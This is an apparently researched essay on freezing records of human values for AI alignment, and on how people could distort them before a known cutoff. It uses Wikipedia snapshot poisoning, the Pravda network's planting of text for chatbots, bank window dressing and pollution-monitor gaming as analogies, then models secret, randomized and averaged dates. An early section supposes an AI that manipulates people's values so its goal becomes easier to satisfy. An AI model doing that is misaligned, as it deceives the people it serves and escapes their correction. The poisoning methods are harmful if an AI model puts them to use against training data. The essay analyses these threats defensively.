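# Secret, randomized and retroactive cutoff dates for records of human values used to guide AI

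## What a value record is and how it can be manipulated before it closes

A value record is stored evidence about what people value, which the designers of an AI system would use to derive the system's aims. It might hold survey answers, transcripts of public deliberations, or texts such as books and laws. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many alignment proposals let evidence about human values accumulate for as long as the system runs. Others would freeze the record at a cutoff date and exclude any later evidence.

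The case for a freeze starts with the fact that people's values change, and that a powerful AI could help change them. A system built to satisfy human values, whatever they turn out to be (an approach researchers call value learning), would study what people want and soon discover that schooling, religion, law and the media all shape it. The system could then do its job either by arranging the world to fit what people want or by nudging them toward wanting something easier to supply. Either way, people would end up content by the standards they then hold.

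Alignment researchers often argue that an intelligent agent will protect its goal from change, because a future self with a different goal would be worse at achieving the current one. But this wouldn't stop an AI from manipulating people's values, because the goal "do what people want" stays the same even when what people want changes.

An AI system told to leave human values alone will still affect them if it does much of importance. Even chess programs have changed how people play chess and how they regard it. Using the values people would have held in a world without AI is impractical because that world does not exist and nobody can survey its inhabitants. Averaging values over a long period only slows the AI's influence on them. A more practical option is to use human values as they stood just before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. People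 from that time left behind surveys, video and most of the internet. Their values don't cover questions nobody had yet faced, which is a real drawback, but the AI can no longer change its instructions by changing what people value.

People can still manipulate a value record before it closes. Anyone who knows the closing date has a reason to manipulate the record before then, as the designers feared the AI would do afterward.

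### The motive to fight over the starting point

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for taking an AI's aims from humanity as a whole. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could then rewrite or replace.

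One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over that starting procedure. He argues for it by asking what advice a stranger could usefully give the programmers. A man who wants to own the world can advise them to hand it to him, but they will remove his name before reading the advice, leaving only a general policy. Yudkowsky then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what rule they would want an atheist American Jew to follow if he were writing the AI. "Study the Qur'an" fails, because he would refuse. The best they can do is tell him to look past his present opinions and include the whole world, so they should follow the same rule. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether two such careful projects would still have something to fight over.

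Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), replied that people still have a motive to shrink the set of those who count, because removing half of humanity would double the weight of everyone left. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defends "everyone now alive" as a Schelling point, a line that people can settle on without bargaining because it is the obvious one. A commenter on the same page is unconvinced and lists alternatives: weight by present influence, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and weight for future generations. The commenter adds that equal weighting seems poorly suited to preventing conflict, since it would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The commenter's argument is stronger, because powerful people can have a good reason to move even an obvious line.

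How much manipulation could harm CEV depends on the evidence the AI works from. Yudkowsky suggests that this might include a complete readout of a person's brain state. Lying to a pollster would not change such a readout, and a wish based on a planted falsehood should disappear once the extrapolation supplies the facts. But nobody can make one, so a record made today could contain only people's words and choices, which are much easier to fake.

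### What a record could contain

*Collective alignment* (2025), a dataset from OpenAI, is a recent example of a value record. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, who read prompts on contested subjects, ranked four candidate answers to each and explained their rankings. They also rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), with numbers further from zero showing that they cared more. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. After internal review, the company adopted some and deferred or rejected others. Participants' answers can therefore already influence an AI's instructions in fairly few steps. This gives participants a reason to exaggerate, since anyone who knows where the ratings go can mark every criterion 10 or −10 to try to give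 their views more weight.

The second dataset, the first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), is far larger. Between November 1 and December 11, 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people in the United States, aged 16 and over, about their hopes and fears for AI and their views on regulation. Anthropic treats the results as a baseline for later rounds and does not claim that they will set its models' aims.

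Neither company describes its dataset as a frozen value record, but the sample sizes suggest what distorting one might take. Among 1,000 respondents, 50 people who coordinate their answers can move a yes-or-no result by up to five percentage points. In Anthropic's Alaska sample of 232, twelve people could do it, while the national figure would require about 2,600. (These sums ignore weighting and assume that the plotters can get into the sample, which a good polling firm makes difficult.)

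### Five kinds of distortion

A temporary push, such as an advertising blitz, a well-timed scare story or a payment for answering in a certain way, changes what people say for a while and then fades. Opinions about AI may be unusually easy to push. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) draws on the PRISM survey, which asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. The paper interprets their short replies as "top of mind" preferences, likely influenced by what respondents had recently seen in the media. The survey did not test how far a campaign would move the answers. The share of a distortion that survives from one period to the next is its persistence, r. If a campaign shifts an answer by eight points and r is 0.5 per month, four points remain after one month and one point after three.

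A lasting change of opinion has an r close to 1. A decade of schooling, religious conversion or a long monopoly over the news can produce one. The effect remains after the people behind it stop spending, so a survey taken years later will still show it. This kind of change is the hardest of the five to classify because it may have been brought about honestly.

Forging or planting documents changes the evidence about people's values without changing the values themselves. A forger might invent survey respondents or backdate letters. Someone could also publish thousands of web pages and wait for the record's compilers to collect them.

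A value record can also be manipulated by changing who is counted, without persuading anyone. Rules about age, language or citizenship decide whose answers enter the record, and they can bias it unintentionally. OpenAI, for example, lists its requirement that participants read English as a source of selection bias. The choice of respondents matters because people differ so much within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a study of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between AI responses that leaned toward opposite poles of two value scales. In each country, every combination of poles drew a substantial share of people. Whoever selects the respondents could therefore control the average result. A group can also add its own members to the record. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone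 with an account on its Claude chatbot to an interview during one week of December 2025, and 80,508 people took part. An organised movement could have encouraged its supporters to join them.

Even a small change in membership could matter greatly under some rules for combining people's wishes. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with a warning about one such rule, in which bargaining starts from a lottery that would make one random person dictator. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to harm everyone else, and that the harm would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the best outcome is worth 1, the lottery carries a 1 percent chance of losing 100, an expected loss as large as the whole gain from the best outcome. The hostile 1 percent could then demand everything in exchange for doing no harm. Under such a rule, adding enough hostile people to make up 1 percent of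 the record could be enough to ruin it.

The last kind of distortion comes from the choice of date by the date-setter, the person or body that picks the cutoff date or the rule that produces it. A date-setter who favours tight limits on AI could close the record in the week after a serious accident, and one who favours loose limits could wait for a medical breakthrough. The record would then lean the way the date-setter wanted, even though all the answers were sincere and all the documents authentic.

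### Planted text: the Pravda network

Of the methods on this list, only planting text for AI systems to absorb has a public history. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites in the network. They published nothing original, only material from Russian state media and friendly influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Its researchers called the practice "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) that run chatbots. They described the motive cautiously, as a "potential intent", in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda,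 aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Researchers disagree about whether such grooming works. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that figure because NewsGuard did not release its full set of prompts and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In the paper's own test, in April 2025, researchers in Britain and Switzerland put 13 prompts to four chatbots. Of 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the falsehood. Nearly all the citations came in reply to questions so obscure that reputable outlets had not covered them. The paper attributes the citations more to these gaps, which it calls data voids, than to grooming. The test was small,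 and the chatbots could search the web, so the results show little about what they had absorbed in training.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. By November 2025 the archive held roughly 40,000 English-language pages from the network, up from 37 a year before. That is still tiny next to a monthly crawl of about 2 billion items. DFRLab could not check whether any model had learned from the pages, because its test model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and most of the network's output came later. Older propaganda gave mixed results. The model completed, almost word for word, an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from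 a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

A value record would be harder to manipulate than a training corpus in some ways and easier in others. Its compilers could choose their sources and exclude known propaganda sites. But a record meant to guide AI has to cover questions that few people have written about, and a few hundred planted pages might be most of what exists on those questions. The data-void explanation is therefore much less reassuring for a value record than for chatbots. Planted text also lasts, because once an archive has copied a page, it stays there even if its author never publishes again.

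### Manipulation and honest advocacy

Suppose a cutoff date becomes public two years in advance, and a church responds with the largest revival campaign in its history. Its leaders say openly that they timed the campaign to get as many believers as possible into the record from which a powerful AI will take its aims. The preachers believe what they preach. The converts answer the surveyors sincerely, and most of them still believe ten years later.

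It is hard to call this fraud. Nobody lied or forged anything, and political parties time their campaigns to elections without anyone thinking the votes invalid. A ban would need an official to judge which conversions are genuine, and that official would have a more dangerous power over the record than the church does. Yet the church would not have spent the money now without the freeze, and rivals with less money cannot do the same. A party that loses an election can also run again, whereas a freeze may never reopen. Revival sermons that dwell on eternal punishment raise a further dispute, because an outsider may see a threat that frightens people out of thinking, while the preacher sees a warning that it would be cruel to withhold.

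CEV suggests asking whether the converts would keep their new belief if they knew all the relevant facts, including why the missionaries came when they did, but nobody can observe the answer. A cruder rule is easier to apply. It counts deception, coercion, bribery and forgery as manipulation, and open persuasion as advocacy, however well timed. This rule would permit the revival. That will not satisfy the church's rivals, who would probably start campaigns of their own, and no rule about honesty would stop this competition. Hiding or moving the deadline might at least slow it, and would not require anyone to judge sincerity.

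### Five countermeasures

The countermeasures below work on the timing or on the evidence and leave motives alone.

- A secret date is a cutoff date that someone has chosen and keeps undisclosed until it has passed.
- A randomized date is a cutoff date that comes from a lottery, which may take place in advance or after the window of possible dates has closed.
- A retroactive date is a cutoff date that already lies in the past when the date-setter announces it.
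- A sealed archive is a stored copy that nobody can later alter without leaving a detectable trace.
- Surprise sampling means measuring people's values at times they did not know of in advance.

No author appears to have proposed any of the five devices as protection for a value record. The nearest proposal is to use values as they stood just before superintelligence, since anyone who adopted that rule after the fact would be setting a retroactive date. But that rule is meant to keep out the AI's influence, and it has no specific safeguard against human campaigners who see the date coming. Yudkowsky once joked that he would settle a different choice by lot, rolling thirteen dice to pick the AI program's random seeds (the numbers that start off its chance processes) and then auctioning the dice on eBay. Evidence about how such devices perform has to come from people who already use them for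 other purposes, such as auditors, auctioneers, financial regulators and courts.

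## What happens when the measurement date is known in advance

No one appears to have frozen a value record on a published date, so there is no direct evidence of how many people would try to distort one or how well they would succeed. But researchers have studied whether people can exploit, or already do exploit, other measurements taken on published dates, including the scheduled copies of Wikipedia that AI developers train on, the year-end reports of large banks and the air-pollution readings of American counties. These cases give some idea of the size of the problem.

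### Wikipedia's scheduled copies

Developers of language models rely heavily on Wikipedia, which supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an influential early model from Google. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of the live site, so developers download complete copies called snapshots. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, makes these on a regular schedule. Until recently, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of every month.

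Anyone can put false text into a Wikipedia article, and volunteer editors usually remove it within minutes. If Wikimedia copies the article during those minutes, the false text stays in the snapshot permanently. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated how often someone who knew the schedule could make this happen. They thought a live test would be unethical, so they instead studied 18 months of past edits to see how long bad ones had lasted. Roughly 32 percent of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. A planted edit fails if it comes after Wikimedia has copied the article, or if an editor removes it before then. Allowing for both, the team calculated that an attacker could have altered 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's documents in a scheduled snapshot, absent any other defence.

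Wikimedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive IP addresses, so nobody could have tried this on every article at once. The 6.5 percent is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit to a typical article would end up in the copy. An attacker targeting only a few articles could improve the odds by trying again after each reversal. Among the 35 other languages the team checked, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, and in 22 of them it was higher than in English.

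Carlini and colleagues consider the attack practical partly because, in earlier experiments, corrupting only 0.01 percent of a dataset was often enough to make a model commit a mistake the attacker had chosen. That result doesn't carry over well to a value record, because an AI would presumably take its aims from the record's general balance, and a handful of altered pages would barely shift that balance on a well-covered subject. The danger would lie mainly in questions that few documents address, as with the Pravda pages.

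The team proposed two defences that keep the snapshot day public. Under random ordering, Wikimedia would copy the articles in an unpredictable sequence over 24 hours. An attacker would have to keep the false text in place all day, but editors detect vandalism in about 2.5 hours on average. The team calculated that this would protect about 90 percent of articles, or fewer if the attacker used fake accounts to restore the text after each removal.

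The other proposal is for Wikimedia to copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. On English Wikipedia, editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave about a fifth as much vandalism in the copy. Other editors' changes would be ignored, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete sound text. Neither random ordering nor a delay would stop someone who made small changes over time that looked reasonable to a human reader.

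A delay would help with the documents in a value record, because compilers could use the extra weeks to find forged letters and planted web pages. It would do much less for survey answers, because compilers can't compare a respondent's opinion with an earlier version and restore it, as a moderator can with a vandalised article. The nearest equivalent would be to ask the same people again later, but a campaign that knew about the second interview could keep going until then.

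Wikimedia staff acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. They have since changed the schedule, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, records a decision of January 12, 2026 to make snapshots monthly and phase out some of the older files in favour of a new export system, whose files staff described as more stable. A related entry, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives guaranteed service levels as the aim. Neither entry mentions random ordering or a delay. An attacker therefore has half as many chances a year, but each still comes on a schedule. The new exports also carry checksums, codes that reveal later changes to a file, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the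 data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Checksums don't reveal false text that was already in the article when Wikimedia copied it.

Developers do not have to wait for the public snapshot, though. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, lets them request copies on their own schedule or follow every edit live. A developer could therefore pick a cutoff time that outsiders would not know.

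The January change was also a small example of the disruption caused by altering a timetable without warning. Wikimedia dropped the copy due on January 20 before announcing the change, and a user complained that this had broken people's workflows. A developer on the project agreed that they should have announced it first.

### Banks at the end of the year

A Wikipedia vandal has to insert something false. Banks can exploit a known date while reporting figures that are accurate for that date.

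About 30 of the world's most important banks, including JPMorgan and HSBC, must hold more capital than smaller rivals, as a cushion against losses. Regulators assign each bank to a "bucket" that determines how much extra it needs, according to BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024). The buckets depend on scores from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the main financial centres, and those scores have been based on year-end values. A bank just above the line between two buckets can therefore save money by cutting back its market activity shortly before the reporting date and building it up again afterwards. Regulators call this window dressing.

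In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz present what they describe as causal evidence of window dressing. The three economists, who work at the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the European Central Bank, used data that regulators collected from banks in a quantitative impact study. Window dressing may have spared as many as 13 EU banks from stricter oversight and larger capital cushions, according to a 2021 BIS paper that Jones (2024) cites in *Global banking watchdog cracks down on big lenders gaming capital rules*. Even half that number would be a lot in a system that covers about 30 banks worldwide.

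Naylor and colleagues point out that the temporary retreat also makes markets more volatile and limits clients' access to them. Outsiders who read the year-end disclosures get a misleading idea of how risky the banks are.

The Basel Committee's March 2024 consultation, *Global systemically important banks*, called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed calculating the scores from averages over the reporting year, which would make any single day matter much less. If a bank held $100 billion of trades but cut them to $80 billion for the last week of the year, its year-end figure would be $80 billion and its daily average $99.6 billion. The committee asked for views on quarter-end, month-end and daily averaging and preferred daily, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. That preference makes sense because quarter-end averaging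 would give banks four known dates to prepare for instead of one.

Business Recorder's *Global banking watchdog cracks down on big lenders gaming capital requirements* reported that the committee suggested January 2027 as a starting date. Daily figures mean more paperwork, and the committee also asked whether to exempt some banks. The burden would be larger for a value record. Banks have their own figures for every working day, but nobody surveys a whole population's values daily, and an average over the past year requires measurements taken throughout that year.

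Window dressing can also make it harder to judge whether a rule has worked. On the day of the consultation, the Basel Committee published a study of the previous decade, which found that the largest banks had become less important to the financial system in every category it measured. The study's explanation was that the banks had adjusted their balance sheets in response to the rules. But if the study used the same year-end values, some of the decline may have lasted only a few days each year.

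### Air pollution on monitored days

Outsiders mostly see the banks' figures for the reporting date. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) examines a case in which satellite data also cover the days missing from the official record.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air and uses ground monitors to check whether counties comply. Running a monitor every day costs roughly twice as much as running it every sixth day ($41,000 a year against $21,000, in EPA figures from 1993), so the agency lets many sites sample only every sixth day. At the end of each year, it publishes the sampling dates for the next. A county that breaks the limits faces tougher rules for its factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects.

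Zou used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 for the areas around 1,193 of these sites. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor on the ground was running. On average, it detected 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution stayed level over the five unmonitored days, dropped on the sixth, when the monitor ran, and returned to its usual level the next day.

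Several comparisons suggest that the schedule caused the dip. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. He also found none around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 six-day sites that closed, the gap disappeared after the closure, because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the rest. Local polluters had evidently been cutting emissions on monitored days, with little sign that they made up for it on other days.

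Most of the 1.6 percent average gap came from times when a county was in danger of breaking the limit. The gap was over 7 percent when the county's particle reading for the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and Zou found no gap when pollution had been far below the standard. A published date therefore led to manipulation only when a bad reading was likely to have consequences.

Factories typically do not have ready access to the previous month's readings, so it is unclear how all the factories in a county could act together. Local governments do have the readings, and they can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings and found that cities were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. He estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 warnings. This is reasonable evidence that some officials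 timed their warnings, but it does not establish that they also coordinated the factories.

The ability to respond quickly also mattered. Large gaps were more common in counties where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing, an industry that ran at roughly 60 percent of capacity and could shift production between days. Coal power plants often run around the clock, and turning them down every sixth day would be expensive.

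Zou considers a random schedule the natural remedy but sees practical problems. Technicians have to collect filters by hand and send them to a laboratory, which makes short notice difficult. If the EPA drew random dates at the start of the year and told only the local agencies, those agencies might tell polluters. More frequent measurement seemed to help without any secrecy. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou detected a response at the sites far from any daily monitor.

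Local governments can keep a high-pollution day out of the record more directly, by switching the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with local pollution alerts, and found clusters of monitors that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An unpredictable date would not prevent this, because the people with a stake in the result operate the monitors. A government that ran its country's part of a value survey could similarly suspend interviews during a wave of protests.

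### How a value record compares

On Wikipedia, in banking and in air monitoring, a brief effort is enough to change the measurement, conditions soon return to normal, and a large reward can depend on conditions at one moment. A value record with a published cutoff date would certainly offer such a reward. Wikimedia makes a new snapshot every month and regulators score banks every year, so anyone who wants to keep distorting the results has to repeat the effort. A freeze of the value record may be final, so a movement trying to influence it could reasonably spend ten years' budget on the last month before the cutoff.

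Most individuals would have little reason to manipulate the record on their own. A bank that improves its balance sheet just for the reporting date keeps the money it saves, but one respondent among 50,000 has almost no effect on an AI's aims. Large-scale manipulation would need organisers, such as parties, churches, companies or governments, much as cleaner air on monitored days seems to have needed help from local officials. Organisers leave more traces than individuals do, so their manipulation should be somewhat easier to detect.

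The reward for manipulation would also depend on how the designers combine people's answers. Banks and counties have the most to gain when they are close to a legal threshold. Similarly, if a majority vote settled each question in a value record, manipulators would concentrate on questions where opinion was almost evenly split, because a shift of one or two percentage points might change the result. If the AI instead weighted each view in proportion to its support, the same shift would bring a small gain on any question, so manipulators would have no reason to favor the close ones.

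How easily a short campaign could shift the record before a known date depends on what the record contains. Exaggerating a survey rating takes no effort, and opinions about AI may be nearly as easy to change for a few weeks. An organiser would struggle to change religious belief or family loyalty much in a month.

Manipulation of a value record might also be harder to detect afterwards. Zou could compare monitored days with five times as many unmonitored ones over 13 years. A value record is frozen only once, so it would be hard to tell whether a sudden shift before the cutoff date came from a campaign or a real change of mind. Pollsters could help by asking the same questions for several years before and after the date.

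The return to normal is the feature a value record is most likely to lack. False text disappears from Wikipedia because editors remove it, and banks and factories go back to full activity because holding back costs them money. No similar pressure restores a person's earlier opinion after a campaign ends. Some opinions would drift back anyway, but others, like those of the revival's converts, could last for years. Organisers who expected opinions to last that long could start well before any likely cutoff date, so knowing the exact day would help them little.

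## Which manipulation an unknown date deters

An unknown cutoff date should be most useful against manipulation whose effects fade within weeks, because the date will probably fall outside those weeks. A small model shows how quickly this protection weakens as the effects last longer.

### A single push

Suppose a value record closes at the end of one of N equally likely months, and no outsider learns which one until all N months are over. An organiser can make a push, such as an advertising campaign, at cost c. The push is worth B to the organiser if it is at full strength when the record closes. Each month it keeps a share r of its strength, so a push that is k months old at the cutoff is worth B × r^k. A push made after the cutoff is worth nothing.

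If the cutoff date is public, the organiser waits until the last month before it to push, and gains B. The push is worthwhile whenever B/c exceeds 1, regardless of persistence.

With an unknown date, a push in month one has a 1/N chance of being fresh at the cutoff, a 1/N chance of being one month old, and so on up to N − 1 months. Its expected value is

(B/N) × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(N−1)).

The sum in brackets is a geometric series, equal to (1 − r^N)/(1 − r) for any r below 1. A push in month two loses the last term of the series, because one of the possible cutoffs has already gone by, and each further month of delay removes another term. The best single push therefore comes in month one. (If r is 0, every month is equally good.) It pays only if its expected value exceeds c, which means

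B/c > N(1 − r)/(1 − r^N).

For a window of 24 months, the threshold is 24 when r is 0, 12 when r is 0.5, about 2.6 when r is 0.9 and about 1.1 when r is 0.99. An organiser who spends $1 million on a scare story that people forget within the month would have to value the result at more than $24 million. If the same money bought a change of opinion with a persistence of 0.99, a result worth about $1.12 million would be enough. Hiding the date therefore does very little to deter lasting manipulation, since the result would have to be worth just over $1 million even if the date were published.

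A longer window helps in the middle of the range. With a ten-year window, the threshold rises from 2.6 to 12 when r is 0.9, but it reaches only 1.7 when r is 0.99.

Planted documents have a persistence of 1 once an archive has copied them, so an unknown date only gives the forger a reason to start early. The same is true of recruiting supporters into the group that gets counted, provided they stay in it. An unknown date does not deter exaggerated survey answers, because respondents know when they are answering a survey. Surveyors could run many rounds without saying which one will count, but respondents could then exaggerate in all of them.

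### When the organiser can afford every month

For manipulation that fades at once, the threshold is 24. Some organisers may be above it, and in their case hiding the date makes matters worse.

Suppose a push has an r of 0, costs c and is worth 30c if it coincides with the cutoff. An organiser who knows the date pushes once, pays c and collects 30c. If the date is unknown, a push in any given month has a 1 in 24 chance of coinciding with the cutoff. It therefore returns 1.25c on average, which is more than it costs, so the organiser pushes in all 24 months. This costs 24c in total, guarantees that the distortion is present at the cutoff, and still leaves the organiser 6c ahead.

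The value record is exactly as distorted as it would have been with a public date, and the public has been exposed to two years of propaganda instead of one month. Secrecy does some good, because it cuts the organiser's profit from 29c to 6c and some organisers won't be able to raise 24c. But it doesn't protect the record if even one well-funded organiser goes ahead.

The deterrent also depends on when the designers announce that the record has closed. Suppose they announce it immediately, and an organiser can make a push that costs c, fades within the month, and is worth 6c if the record closes that month. At the start, with 24 possible months, a push returns an average of 6c/24, or a quarter of its cost, so the organiser waits. But each month without an announcement leaves fewer possible dates. Once only five months remain, the chance that the record closes in the current month is at least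 1 in 5, so a push returns at least 1.2c and the organiser pushes every month until the announcement. The record has a 5 in 24 chance of closing in those last five months, so the organiser succeeds about 21 percent of the time. If the designers had announced nothing until the whole window was over, the organiser would never have pushed.

In the first case, however, silence lengthens the campaign from an average of 12.5 months to the full 24, because the organiser with a push worth 30c would stop as soon as the designers announced the closure. Designers would have to guess which kind of organiser they face.

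### Averages and medians in the open

The designers could instead announce that they will measure opinion in every one of the 24 months and use the average. A push in month one then adds its full strength to the first month's figure, r times its strength to the second, r² to the third, and so on. The designers divide the total by 24. If the reward is proportional to the shift in the record, the push is worth

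(B/24) × (1 + r + r² + … + r^23),

which is the expected value under an unknown date. The threshold is the same for every r, and there is nothing to keep secret. The Basel Committee's plan to average banks' daily figures uses the same arithmetic.

If somebody pushes anyway, an eight-point push that fades at once is certain to shift the 24-month average by a third of a point. With a single hidden date, the same push has a 1 in 24 chance of causing an eight-point error and otherwise causes none. For a record that may never reopen, the small certain error looks safer. Averaging doesn't prevent the perverse case, in which an organiser whose push is worth 30 times its cost still pushes in all 24 months.

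Averaging and a hidden date both treat sincere changes of mind the same way as manipulation. If new facts persuade people in month 20, the average gives the new opinion a weight of 5 in 24, and a hidden date would have had a 5 in 24 chance of falling late enough to include it.

Secrecy does help deter manipulation when the reward is all or nothing. Suppose that a majority decides a question, that support stands at 49 percent, and that each push costs c and adds five points for one month only. Under the open average, five pushes add 25 points spread over 24 months, which lifts the average to just above 50. An organiser who values victory at 10c can therefore secure it for 5c. Under an unknown date, each push has a 1 in 24 chance of winning, so its expected return is about 0.4c and it isn't worth making. The advantage of secrecy is greatest on close questions. With support at 46 percent, the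 organiser would need 20 pushes to raise the average above 50, which is close to the 24 that would guarantee success against a hidden date. Weighting views in proportion to their support would remove most of this reason for secrecy.

Cost is the other exception. Nobody could easily repeat a national deliberation every month if it brings hundreds of people together for several days, and a single measurement leaves nothing to average. The problem is smaller for surveys, because pollsters can interview part of the sample each month. Spread over two years, Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans would need about 2,170 interviews a month. The fieldwork would cost more to organise, but the final average would use as many answers as a single survey of the full sample.

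A median resists short campaigns better than an average does. The designers would sort the 24 monthly figures and take the midpoint between the twelfth and thirteenth. If support is steady at 40 percent and a campaign lifts it to 48 percent for three months, 21 of the figures are still 40 percent, so the median is too. Real monthly figures vary, so a brief campaign might move the median slightly.

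The table gives the value a single push must have, as a multiple of its cost, before it pays.

| Persistence per month (r) | Known date | Unknown date, or open average | Open median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 | never pays |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | about 2,700 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The median has a weakness that a table of single pushes doesn't show. An organiser who keeps support at 48 percent for 13 months out of 24 moves the median the whole eight points. With an r of 0, this costs 13c, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values the result at more than 13c. Against the average or an unknown date, pushing is worthwhile only for an organiser who values the result at more than 24c. The median suits designers who expect many small, brief campaigns, and the average suits those who fear one rich organiser. Neither offers much protection against a push with an r of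 0.99.

### How long persuasion by AI lasts

Researchers have measured how much of the effect lasts for one kind of push, conversations with AI systems. Organisers might well use this kind, since a chatbot can talk to a great many people at once.

Shifts in opinions on policy fade quickly at first. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month after people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Costello (2025), a psychologist who studies AI persuasion, reported in a social-media post that 30 to 40 percent of the shift in attitudes remained five weeks after conversations about immigration, although the follow-up fell in the last month of the 2024 US election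 campaign. If r were 0.4 every month, a push would have to be worth more than 14 times its cost to be profitable against an unknown date in a 24-month window.

A much longer follow-up suggests that r doesn't stay at 0.4. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. In September 2026 the team surveyed 2,782 of them again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, with a median of 10. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which the paper gives as 14 percent of the original.

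With a constant r of 0.4, about a hundredth of 1 percent would have survived ten months. The effect seems to fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, presumably because some people forget the conversation and others really have changed their minds. The two studies used different models and issues, so any curve that joins them is rough. If 40 percent of a push survives the first month and then fades steadily to 14 percent of its original strength by month ten, adding up the push's strength over 24 months gives a threshold of about 5.5. An unknown date would then deter an organiser who valued the result at three or four times the cost of the push, but not one who valued it at ten times.

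That figure is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the surviving effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or from about 3 to 26 percent of the original effect. If r were constant over ten months, that range would correspond to an r from 0.71 to 0.87 and a threshold from about 7 down to 3. The team did not preregister the follow-up (publish the plan in advance) and asked people about conversations they had held only once or a few times. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or build on it. This matters because an organiser with a cheap chatbot would have no reason to stop at one conversation per person.

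Human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, had a less lasting effect. Their combined effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. If this result holds outside text conversations, an unknown date should work somewhat better against a campaign by door-to-door volunteers than against one run by chatbots. Effects on behavior may fade faster than effects on opinion. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised far more money for Save the Children than canvassers did. When they gave the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect.

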